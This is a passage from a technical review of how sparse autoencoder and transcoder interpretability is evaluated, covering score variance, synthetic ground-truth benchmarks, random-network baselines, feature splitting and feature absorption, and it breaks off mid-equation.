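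They doubt that this explains most of the variation, because the scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which they describe as two general web corpora. The Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so the two are less alike than that description suggests. A better reason for doubt is that the scores are unstable even across new draws from a single corpus. Changing the corpus also changes the ten texts, so some of the apparent effect of the corpus must come from the new sample. Separating the two effects would require several draws from each corpus, which the study didn't have.

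A latent's score can stay fairly stable across datasets even when its apparent meaning changes, which matters for judging monosemanticity. In one of the study's examples, a Pythia latent looked like a detector of bacterial infections on the Pile (simulation score 0.874) and of computer viruses on GitHub code (0.793). The researchers suggest that it captures a broader concept of viruses or infection. That is plausible, but the latent could also have two meanings, only one of which appears in each corpus.

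The other example, a latent from Apertus-8B, is harder to explain as one concept. The explainer described it as headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributions of statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.677 and 0.823. A researcher who tested this latent on one corpus would get a clear description with a decent score, and could repeat the result on another corpus without noticing that the meaning had changed.

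The corpus also affects which latents a researcher can score. Of the Pythia latents in the study, 258 fired on the Pile sample and 215 on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating texts removed about half of the Apertus latents.

### Pipeline against architecture

The four pipeline choices together account for more variance than the type of SAE, for every score and on both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. The type of SAE accounts for at most 3% in every case except detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounts for 15%. These shares leave out differences between latents and add up to about 100%, so they describe how the five sources compare with one another.

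This is strong evidence about individual latents but weaker evidence about comparisons between SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score differed by 0.021 between the best and worst SAE type, and by 0.018 between the highest and lowest draw. SAE type therefore affects the average about as much as the draw does, yet the decomposition attributes 1% to SAE type and 20% to the draw. The draw's share seems to come mostly from individual latents' scores changing between draws. The researchers couldn't measure such changes between SAE types, because a latent in one dictionary has no counterpart in another.

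Average scores are much steadier than the scores of individual latents because the noise largely cancels. Chanin ran SAEBench's automated interpretability score five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, each time on a new random sample of 1,000 latents. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs. Chanin calculates that when two SAEs are each scored once, a gap of 0.016 is enough to rule out this kind of noise as the explanation at the 95% level.

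That threshold doesn't account for a change of corpus or scorer, or for random variation between training runs. Chanin also trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. The variants couldn't be confidently distinguished by their interpretability scores, because the scores varied too much between training runs and between checkpoints. A small gap between two similar SAEs can therefore recur when the same two are scored again and still not reflect a difference in their designs.

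### Are transcoder latents easier to interpret?

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares the average scores of transcoders and sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP layers of the same models. It also introduces the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output so that the latents don't have to reproduce the simplest part of what the layer does.

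They used EleutherAI's pipeline for SAE latents, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, and tested each description on 50 activating and 50 silent texts. The researchers tested 500 latents per model for fuzzing and detection, and 50 for simulation. Skip transcoders scored higher every time (SAE first, skip transcoder second):

| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation |
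|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 81.1 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 0.35 / 0.44 |

The margins run from about 4 to 15 percentage points for fuzzing and from 4 to 14 for detection. The researchers trained ordinary transcoders only on Pythia-160M, where they did almost as well as skip transcoders but distorted the model's predictions more than SAEs did. Skip transcoders distorted the predictions less than SAEs did.

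The variance study didn't include transcoders, so its finding that SAE type matters little doesn't contradict this result. Its evidence that individual scores are noisy is also a weak objection. Paulo and colleagues report no error bars, but even if half the latents scored 100% and half scored 50%, the gap would have a standard error of only about 1.6 points with 500 latents of each kind. The smallest detection margin, 3.8 points on Gemma, is more than twice that. In the variance study, a new draw moved the average detection and fuzzing scores by less than two points. Much of any such shift would cancel here because the same procedure tested both kinds of latent.

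For simulation scores, with 50 latents and a standard deviation of 0.3, typical of the variance study, the standard error on a gap is 0.06. Each of the gaps of about 0.1 on Llama and Gemma could therefore be due to chance, though all five gaps are in the same direction.

Each comparison still used only one corpus, and a single model served as explainer and scorer throughout, so a corpus or model that happened to suit transcoder latents would inflate every margin. The gap appears on two corpora, the Pile for the Pythia models and the web corpus FineWeb for the others, which partly eases the concern about corpus choice. A list of the best individual transcoder latents would not be reliable without repeated draws. The Gemma margin is small enough for differences between training runs to matter, and the paper reports no repeated training.

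The transcoders had fewer latents that fire very often, which may explain part of the gap because such latents are hard to describe. The comparison also covers only SAEs trained on MLP outputs, so it doesn't show that transcoders beat SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide independent evidence that doesn't rely on descriptions. They built a small language model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and measured how closely the learned latents matched those vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher with other sparsity settings and two newer designs,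 each with three random seeds.

This supports the claim that transcoders come closer to what a layer computes, but the set-up favours them. The transcoder has the same mathematical form as the layer it imitates, and it receives the layer's input, which the SAE doesn't. Its form would match an ordinary MLP less closely.

### A stability check and a reporting list

To catch unreliable scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose scoring the same latents several times while changing only one part of the pipeline, preferably the draw because it is the easiest to repeat. The intraclass correlation (ICC) should be at least 0.5, and the top-ranked latents from different runs should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

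In their own data, detection narrowly passes the overlap test on Pythia-160M, with top-ten overlap at 2.09 times chance, but fails on ICC. The overlap threshold of twice chance is lenient, since it can still mean fewer than one shared latent in ten.

The check suits claims about particular latents. When the claim is that one SAE beats another on average, the check can fail even if the comparison is sound, as the steady detection averages show. Repeating the whole comparison on several draws and corpora tests that claim more directly, because it shows whether the gap keeps its sign and rough size.

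They also ask researchers to report five things:

- the corpus, with its size and domain
- the number of activating texts and how the researcher chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the scorer, which their study never varied. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge. The two judges' scores correlated above 0.81 for every training method, but two models from the same family probably share many biases. Paulo and Belrose compared models from different developers on the intruder test, which needs no explainer. Over 56 latents, four capable models' scores correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91, but with Llama 3.1 8B's at only 0.58 to 0.65. Each model judged 100 sets of texts per latent, far more than the 20 texts used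 for each detection score in the variance study.

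## Testing a score on known features and on random directions

Researchers can check whether a score is valid by applying it where they already know what the answer should be. Repeating a measurement can't show this. They can invent features, build activations from them, and see whether the SAEs that score well have found those features. They can also apply the score where there is little to find, because they have fixed part of the SAE at random values or left the network untrained. If the score stays high there, a high score can't establish that an SAE has found real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs both on invented features and with random parts.

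### Invented features in a crowded space

For the first experiment they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of a few of them:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if not, and *c*ᵢ is its strength, which varies moderately around 1. About 20 features are present at a time. The researchers trained four types of SAE on these activations: BatchTopK, Matryoshka, TopK (which keeps the largest activations for each input separately) and JumpReLU (which learns a firing threshold for each latent). Each had 3,200 latents, enough for exactly one per feature, with about 20 active at a time.

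They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the nearest decoder direction:

$$R(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \frac{\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{f}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

They count a similarity of 0.8 as a good match. At that similarity, the latent is 37 degrees from the feature, and 36% of its squared length is perpendicular to the feature. This threshold is fairly lenient but well above chance, since the nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a similarity of only about 0.34 to a given feature.

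When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They then made the firing rates more realistic, ranging from about one input in 16 for the most common features to one in 316,000 for the rarest. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%.

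The second set of figures is not as bad as it looks, because almost all the recovered features were common ones. With rates spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK had therefore found the directions behind almost all firings. Yet its explained variance was no higher than that of SAEs that missed most of the features, so explained variance is a poor guide to recovery here. The result with equal rates is more concerning, because no feature was rare.

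Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features fire independently, unlike those in real networks, and argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. Correlated features may be harder to recover, but the interference between features in their data is unusually strong. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 19 other active features add interference of roughly √19 × 0.1, or 0.44, to a feature whose own strength is about 1. A network with thousands of dimensions could have much less interference, so the 7 to 9% is not an estimate of how many features SAEs recover from language models.

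### When recovery is possible at all

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates interference with an example of three features in two dimensions. The second and third features point in opposite directions. If the three have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposing pair nearly cancels, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that is optimal under the paper's loss estimates the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it greatly underestimates the strongest feature and misses the third. No other method could do better from this activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation.

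The decoder directions in this example match the true features perfectly, so the cosine test would show full recovery even though the latents' activations are wrong. Cosine similarity measures the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction, but not whether the latent fires at the right times. A claim that a latent has one meaning is usually about when it fires, so it needs a separate check.

Cui and colleagues prove that recovery generally fails for features arranged in such opposing patterns, unless the features are so sparse that two are almost never present together. Their proof covers a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and whose encoder and decoder share weights. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which the data do determine the features, even if their number is unknown. Each activation may contain only a limited number of features,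 the features must be nearly at right angles, and there must be at least as many data points as features. The first two conditions depend on the true features, which are unknown in a language model, so they can't be checked directly.

### A more realistic answer key

*SynthSAEBench* builds its data to resemble a language model more closely. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features can be active only when another is, just as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. Interference, estimated roughly as before, is about 0.2, less than half that in the 100-dimensional experiment. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because the paper assumes that real SAEs also have fewer latents than there are true features.

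The benchmark scores directions and firing separately. For directions, it pairs latents with features one to one so that total similarity is as high as possible, then reports the average similarity of the pairs. This is stricter than taking the nearest latent for each feature, which lets one latent match several features. For firing, it computes an F1 score for how well each latent detects its best-matching feature.

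Among the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score for detecting the features, about 0.88, but classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the same activations. So the activations contained information about the features that the SAEs failed to extract. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly. As the researchers packed the features more tightly, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

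Even when the true features are known, the ranking of SAEs can depend on the set-up. Korznikov and colleagues tested their own SAEs of four types on this benchmark, and Matryoshka did worst. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest latent was 0.309 for Matryoshka and 0.644 for TopK. They used different training settings and the nearest-latent measure, and either could explain the reversal. A claim that an SAE "recovers the true features" of synthetic data therefore needs a stated matching rule as well as a cut-off.

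Chanin used the same artificial data to test the benchmarks, training 35 SAEs of five types and adding a perfect one, whose latents were true features with exactly the right activations. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents, and its scores mostly rose with recovery of the true features. Their rank correlation with the average matched similarity was 0.82 when the classifier used 16 latents and the concepts combined features the SAE had room for with ones it did not. But on single features, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their average similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a near-perfect probing score when its directions are far from the true ones.

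Spurious correlation removal, another common benchmark, did much worse. It measures how far a researcher can correct a deliberately biased classifier by switching off a few latents. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, the scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with recovery, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Without knowing the true features, nobody could have been sure that the benchmark was at fault rather than the SAEs.

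Success on artificial data is a weaker guide to real models than failure is. *SynthSAEBench* is meant as a minimum test, because its features are linear directions by construction, the case SAEs are designed for. It reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs having better latents despite worse reconstruction. This suggests it captures some of the same difficulties, but real networks may have others that nobody has thought to include.

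In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) redesigned the TopK SAE, partly by giving it a more powerful encoder, and measured how closely dictionaries from different random starts agreed. The redesign improved agreement on synthetic data but not on a language model's activations. On data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.999 for the redesigned SAE and 0.606 for the standard one. On activations from Pythia-160M, it was 0.797 for the redesigned SAE and 0.813 for the standard one. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that either dictionary is correct, but as Nelson and colleagues point out, two dictionaries that disagree can't both be correct.

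### Models whose features are partly known

Games are a compromise between invented data and language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The models never saw a board, but earlier work had shown that their activations encode one. The researchers therefore had a list of likely features, such as "there is a knight on f3", with 768 piece-and-square combinations for chess.

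Their coverage score takes the latent that best detects each property and averages the results:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,\,t} F_1(i,t;g)$$

*G* is the set of properties, *i* is a latent, and *t* is the activation, as a share of the latent's maximum, above which it counts as firing. A second score, reconstruction, asks how well one can rebuild the whole board using only latents that are right about a property at least 95% of the time when they fire. The researchers also trained SAEs on a version of each model with random weights, and compared them with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the correct labels:

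| What reads the activations | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both scores clearly separate trained models from random ones. The SAEs also did much better on reconstruction than on coverage, which suggests that many latents are accurate but narrow. For example, if a latent fires only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled, it reliably indicates the knight but doesn't fire when the knight is there and the king hasn't castled. Such a latent helps reconstruct the board but lowers coverage, even if the network uses the combination as a feature. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties researchers think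 to include. The catalogue therefore lists properties the network plausibly represents rather than its ground-truth basis.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) applies the same idea to language, using a task in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. It compares SAEs with a dictionary built from labelled examples of the task. The SAEs found interpretable features but gave less control over the model's answers than the labelled dictionary. They sometimes missed a concept that mattered to the answer because another concept with slightly larger activations overshadowed it. An evaluator who scored only the existing latents would not notice this omission. But the comparison requires researchers to understand a task well enough to label its features, which they can't yet do for most of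 what a language model does.

### SAEs with random parts

For tests that need real text, such as automated interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations and fixed parts of the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder trains as usual.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, but the training code pulls it back whenever its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls below 0.8. The encoder again trains freely.
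- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder train.

The main comparison uses BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active per token. For interpretability, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents and then used each description to judge 50 activating and 50 silent texts. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. The other tests were sparse probing and an editing test, in which the researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, to change the country the model names without changing other facts about the city. Averaged over three training runs, the results were:

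| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. No single baseline performed about as well as the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder also used some information from the data, because the researchers drew its random directions with the same covariance as real activations.

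Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons across three layers of two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance every time, on one-latent probing 21 times and on editing 20 times. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons can't show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

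The editing result also depends heavily on one layer. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines had little room to score lower.

### How random the baselines really are

The conclusion to draw from these results depends on how much the baselines could still learn. An interpretability score depends on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and it trains freely in both decoder baselines. A latent in the soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned to fire on one concept while adding a mostly arbitrary direction to the reconstruction, in which case its high interpretability score would be correct.

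The frozen encoder is a better test of the interpretability score because its firing patterns are largely random. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. On average, then, the score distinguishes learned firing patterns from largely random ones. But the score is unreliable for judging an individual latent, because a threshold of 0.7 would still pass nearly a third of the frozen encoder's latents.

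The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also learn more than the name suggests. If **r** is a latent's random starting direction and **u** is any direction at right angles to it, training can move the latent as far as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with **u**. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Almost any latent could therefore move from 0.02 to about 0.6 with a feature that was useful for reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within any latent's permitted range is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but not partial learning of this kind. A similarity of 0.6 would still fail the 0.8 mark from their experiment with invented features.

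They partly answered this objection by also trying tighter limits. With the limit at 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. The editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the one-latent probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637. Reaching these scores therefore takes little movement of the decoder, though the encoder was still free to learn. They did not report interpretability under the tighter limits.

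The experiments show that an SAE can score high without having discovered the network's features, but they don't show that the latents are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues found latents in their baselines with coherent meanings, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", and they describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. Such a latent can count as monosemantic under the shared-concept reading, even if its decoder direction is too arbitrary for it to count under the true-feature reading.

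One of their other conclusions does not follow. When they froze parts of TopK SAEs on real activations, the frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. They took this as a sign that TopK had succeeded with invented features only because the set-up was simple. But if these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, a small gap in the scores can't show that the trained TopK SAE failed to find them.

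### SAEs on networks that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the language model. Shuffling descriptions between latents tests whether the scorer uses the description, whereas this tests whether the pattern it describes has to come from training. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

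- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same randomised model, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time

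Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and did the fuzzing test. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if every correctly marked text ranks above every incorrectly marked one. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider on the smallest model, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. A subset of the experiments, run with ten times as much SAE training data, gave similar results.

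The control also helps check whether the scores came from a flaw in the test. Chen found that the positions of the marks can reveal the answer in some fuzzing tests, including those from the EleutherAI library that Heap and colleagues built on. If such a cue explained most of the scores, the control should have scored well too, since the same code prepared its texts. It scored near chance, which suggests that the randomised models' latents do follow patterns that the scorer can recognise.

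Most of those patterns appear to be simple. Latents from the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, such as "papers", "tasks" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low when one token accounts for nearly all the activation. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, where one expects more abstract features, but not in those of the randomised models. Only the trained model had latents that responded to a wide range of tokens and still scored well.

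Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. First, the text may already have a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. If an input is a sparse combination of features, **x** = **Dz** plus noise, multiplying it by a random matrix **W** gives **WDz** plus transformed noise. The multiplication changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of **z** active. Second, random networks may make their inputs look sparser, or even create sparse structure that wasn't there. When the researchers passed dense random inputs through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with almost as few active latents as when the inputs were sparse. They found some support for both explanations and leave open which matters more.

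The first explanation may also account for why the random-model control worked in chess but not here. A list of moves doesn't give every piece's position, so a network has to compute it, and a random network can't. But the word "papers" is already in the text, and a random network represents it consistently, so an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues add that useful concepts in board games may not be sparse the way words are.

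A latent for "papers" in a random network can count as monosemantic on the shared-concept reading, so its high fuzzing score isn't an error, but the score isn't evidence that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. An evaluator who wants evidence of learned features could run the same test on a randomised copy of the model and compare latents with similar token entropy between the two, because an average over all latents can hide the abstract ones that only the trained model has.

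## Changing the dictionary size: splitting and absorption

A dictionary's size affects what its latents mean. In a larger sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations, some latents cover concepts that the smaller one missed, while others split concepts that the smaller one already had. A latent can therefore seem to represent one concept until a larger dictionary splits it into several.

### One latent becomes several

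Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one that seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

One of the three features fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the researchers decoded the examples that activated it most strongly, they found ordinary text.

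The split between letters and digits reflects a real difference in which tokens come next. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another, and the digit latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does. The two latents otherwise promote largely the same tokens, so the broad latent in the small dictionary also described something real.

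Latents for mathematical text split in a similar way. The latent for "the" in mathematical text, discussed earlier, promotes general mathematical words. In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, one narrower latent covers machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while another covers abstract algebra and topology and promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents can also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits don't form a strict tree.

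Templeton and colleagues found a much broader latent in their dictionary of one million latents. It fires on misspelled variable names in three programming languages, and on division by zero, array overflows and invalid inputs to functions, but not on a typo in English prose. When the researchers artificially raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. They concluded that the latent represents a wide range of code errors, but suspected that the model has many features for different kinds of error.

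Suppose a larger dictionary replaced this latent with five narrower ones, each for one kind of error, and all five scored well. On the shared-concept reading, the original latent was monosemantic, because an error in code is a single concept and most concepts have kinds. But a latent for both Korean text and HTTP requests would also split into latents that score well, so splitting alone can't show whether the original had one meaning or several. On the true-feature reading, whether it was monosemantic depends on whether the network uses a general feature for errors, only the five specific ones, or all six.

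Splitting can also change the share of latents that pass a test. Suppose 80 of 100 latents pass. In a larger dictionary, each of those 80 splits into five that also pass, while the 20 failures stay as they are. The share rises from 80% to 95%, although the larger dictionary covers the same concepts.

The share can also fall. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which scores latents by the part they play in the network's computation, found lower pass rates on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents, than on Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384. It suggests that the larger dictionary may have about the same number of specialised latents, which would make them a smaller share of the total. Several latents may also divide a concept, so that each carries a weaker signal. The two language models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size.

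### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some dictionary size gives the right set of latents. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent:

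$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i\in S} z_i\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j\in L} z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

*S* is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE, *L* is the set taken from the larger one, and **b** is a weighted average of the two SAEs' decoder biases. If adding a latent from the larger SAE reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice. The researchers then replace the similar latents from the smaller SAE with the new one.

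Testing every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) were novel, and adding them reduced the error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

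This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Larger dictionaries, up to 12,288 latents, kept adding novel latents. Leask and colleagues also cite Templeton and colleagues, whose larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. The 43% figure is less informative because it depends on the cut-off. On Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.4 after looking at which latents improved the reconstruction.

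Some of the remaining latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. The researchers illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, so that a blue square activates two. It can also use nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because fewer are active at a time. Each of the nine would have a short, accurate description and could pass any test based on examples, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

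In their second method, they looked for such combinations directly by training another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

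The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which is better evidence that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

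A latent can have a single meaning even if its direction breaks down into parts. On the shared-concept reading, the Einstein latent has one meaning if it fires only on Einstein. Einstein was a scientist, so if no "scientist" latent fires with it, the Einstein latent has to include that information in its own direction.

### New starting weights, different latents

Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match when they compared SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions.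 They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the latents were shared, and on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were. The difference from the 94% probably comes mostly from the training method and the dictionary size. Leask and colleagues used smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, trained with the older penalty on total activation. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with this penalty share more of their latents than TopK SAEs do, even at the same sparsity, and that the shared fraction falls as the dictionary grows.

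They then trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of lacking a match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would have had no match in any of them. So some latents recur in most runs, while many others seem to appear in only one.

Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better detection scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One latent, described as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865, although its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10. The researchers chose this example for its high score, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a latent can look monosemantic even if it would not appear in a second training run.

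Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses. The results rule out a complete list, but individual latents could still match true features. If a layer has far more features than the dictionary has latents, each run may find a different selection. The nine SAEs have about 100,000 unmatched latents in total, which is a lot for so small a model but not impossible under superposition.

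The effect of dictionary size doesn't settle whether SAEs select their features from a fixed list. Two random selections from such a list should overlap more as they get larger, but the overlap between SAEs fell as their dictionaries grew. However, small dictionaries may agree because they all learn the most common features, and larger ones may need more training. Training for longer did increase the overlap.

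### How a general latent develops gaps

In feature splitting, narrower latents replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of its cases because more specific latents fire on them instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified absorption and showed how training for sparsity can cause it.

Take two features at right angles, **f**₁ for "starts with S" and **f**₂ for the word "short". Whenever the second is present, so is the first. One latent for each would need both to fire on "short". But the SAE can also use the following weights, where δ is between 0 and 1:

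$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2,\quad \mathbf{e}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2,\qquad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1,\quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$$

Here **e** is a latent's encoder direction and **d** its decoder direction. On "short", the first latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the second has an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

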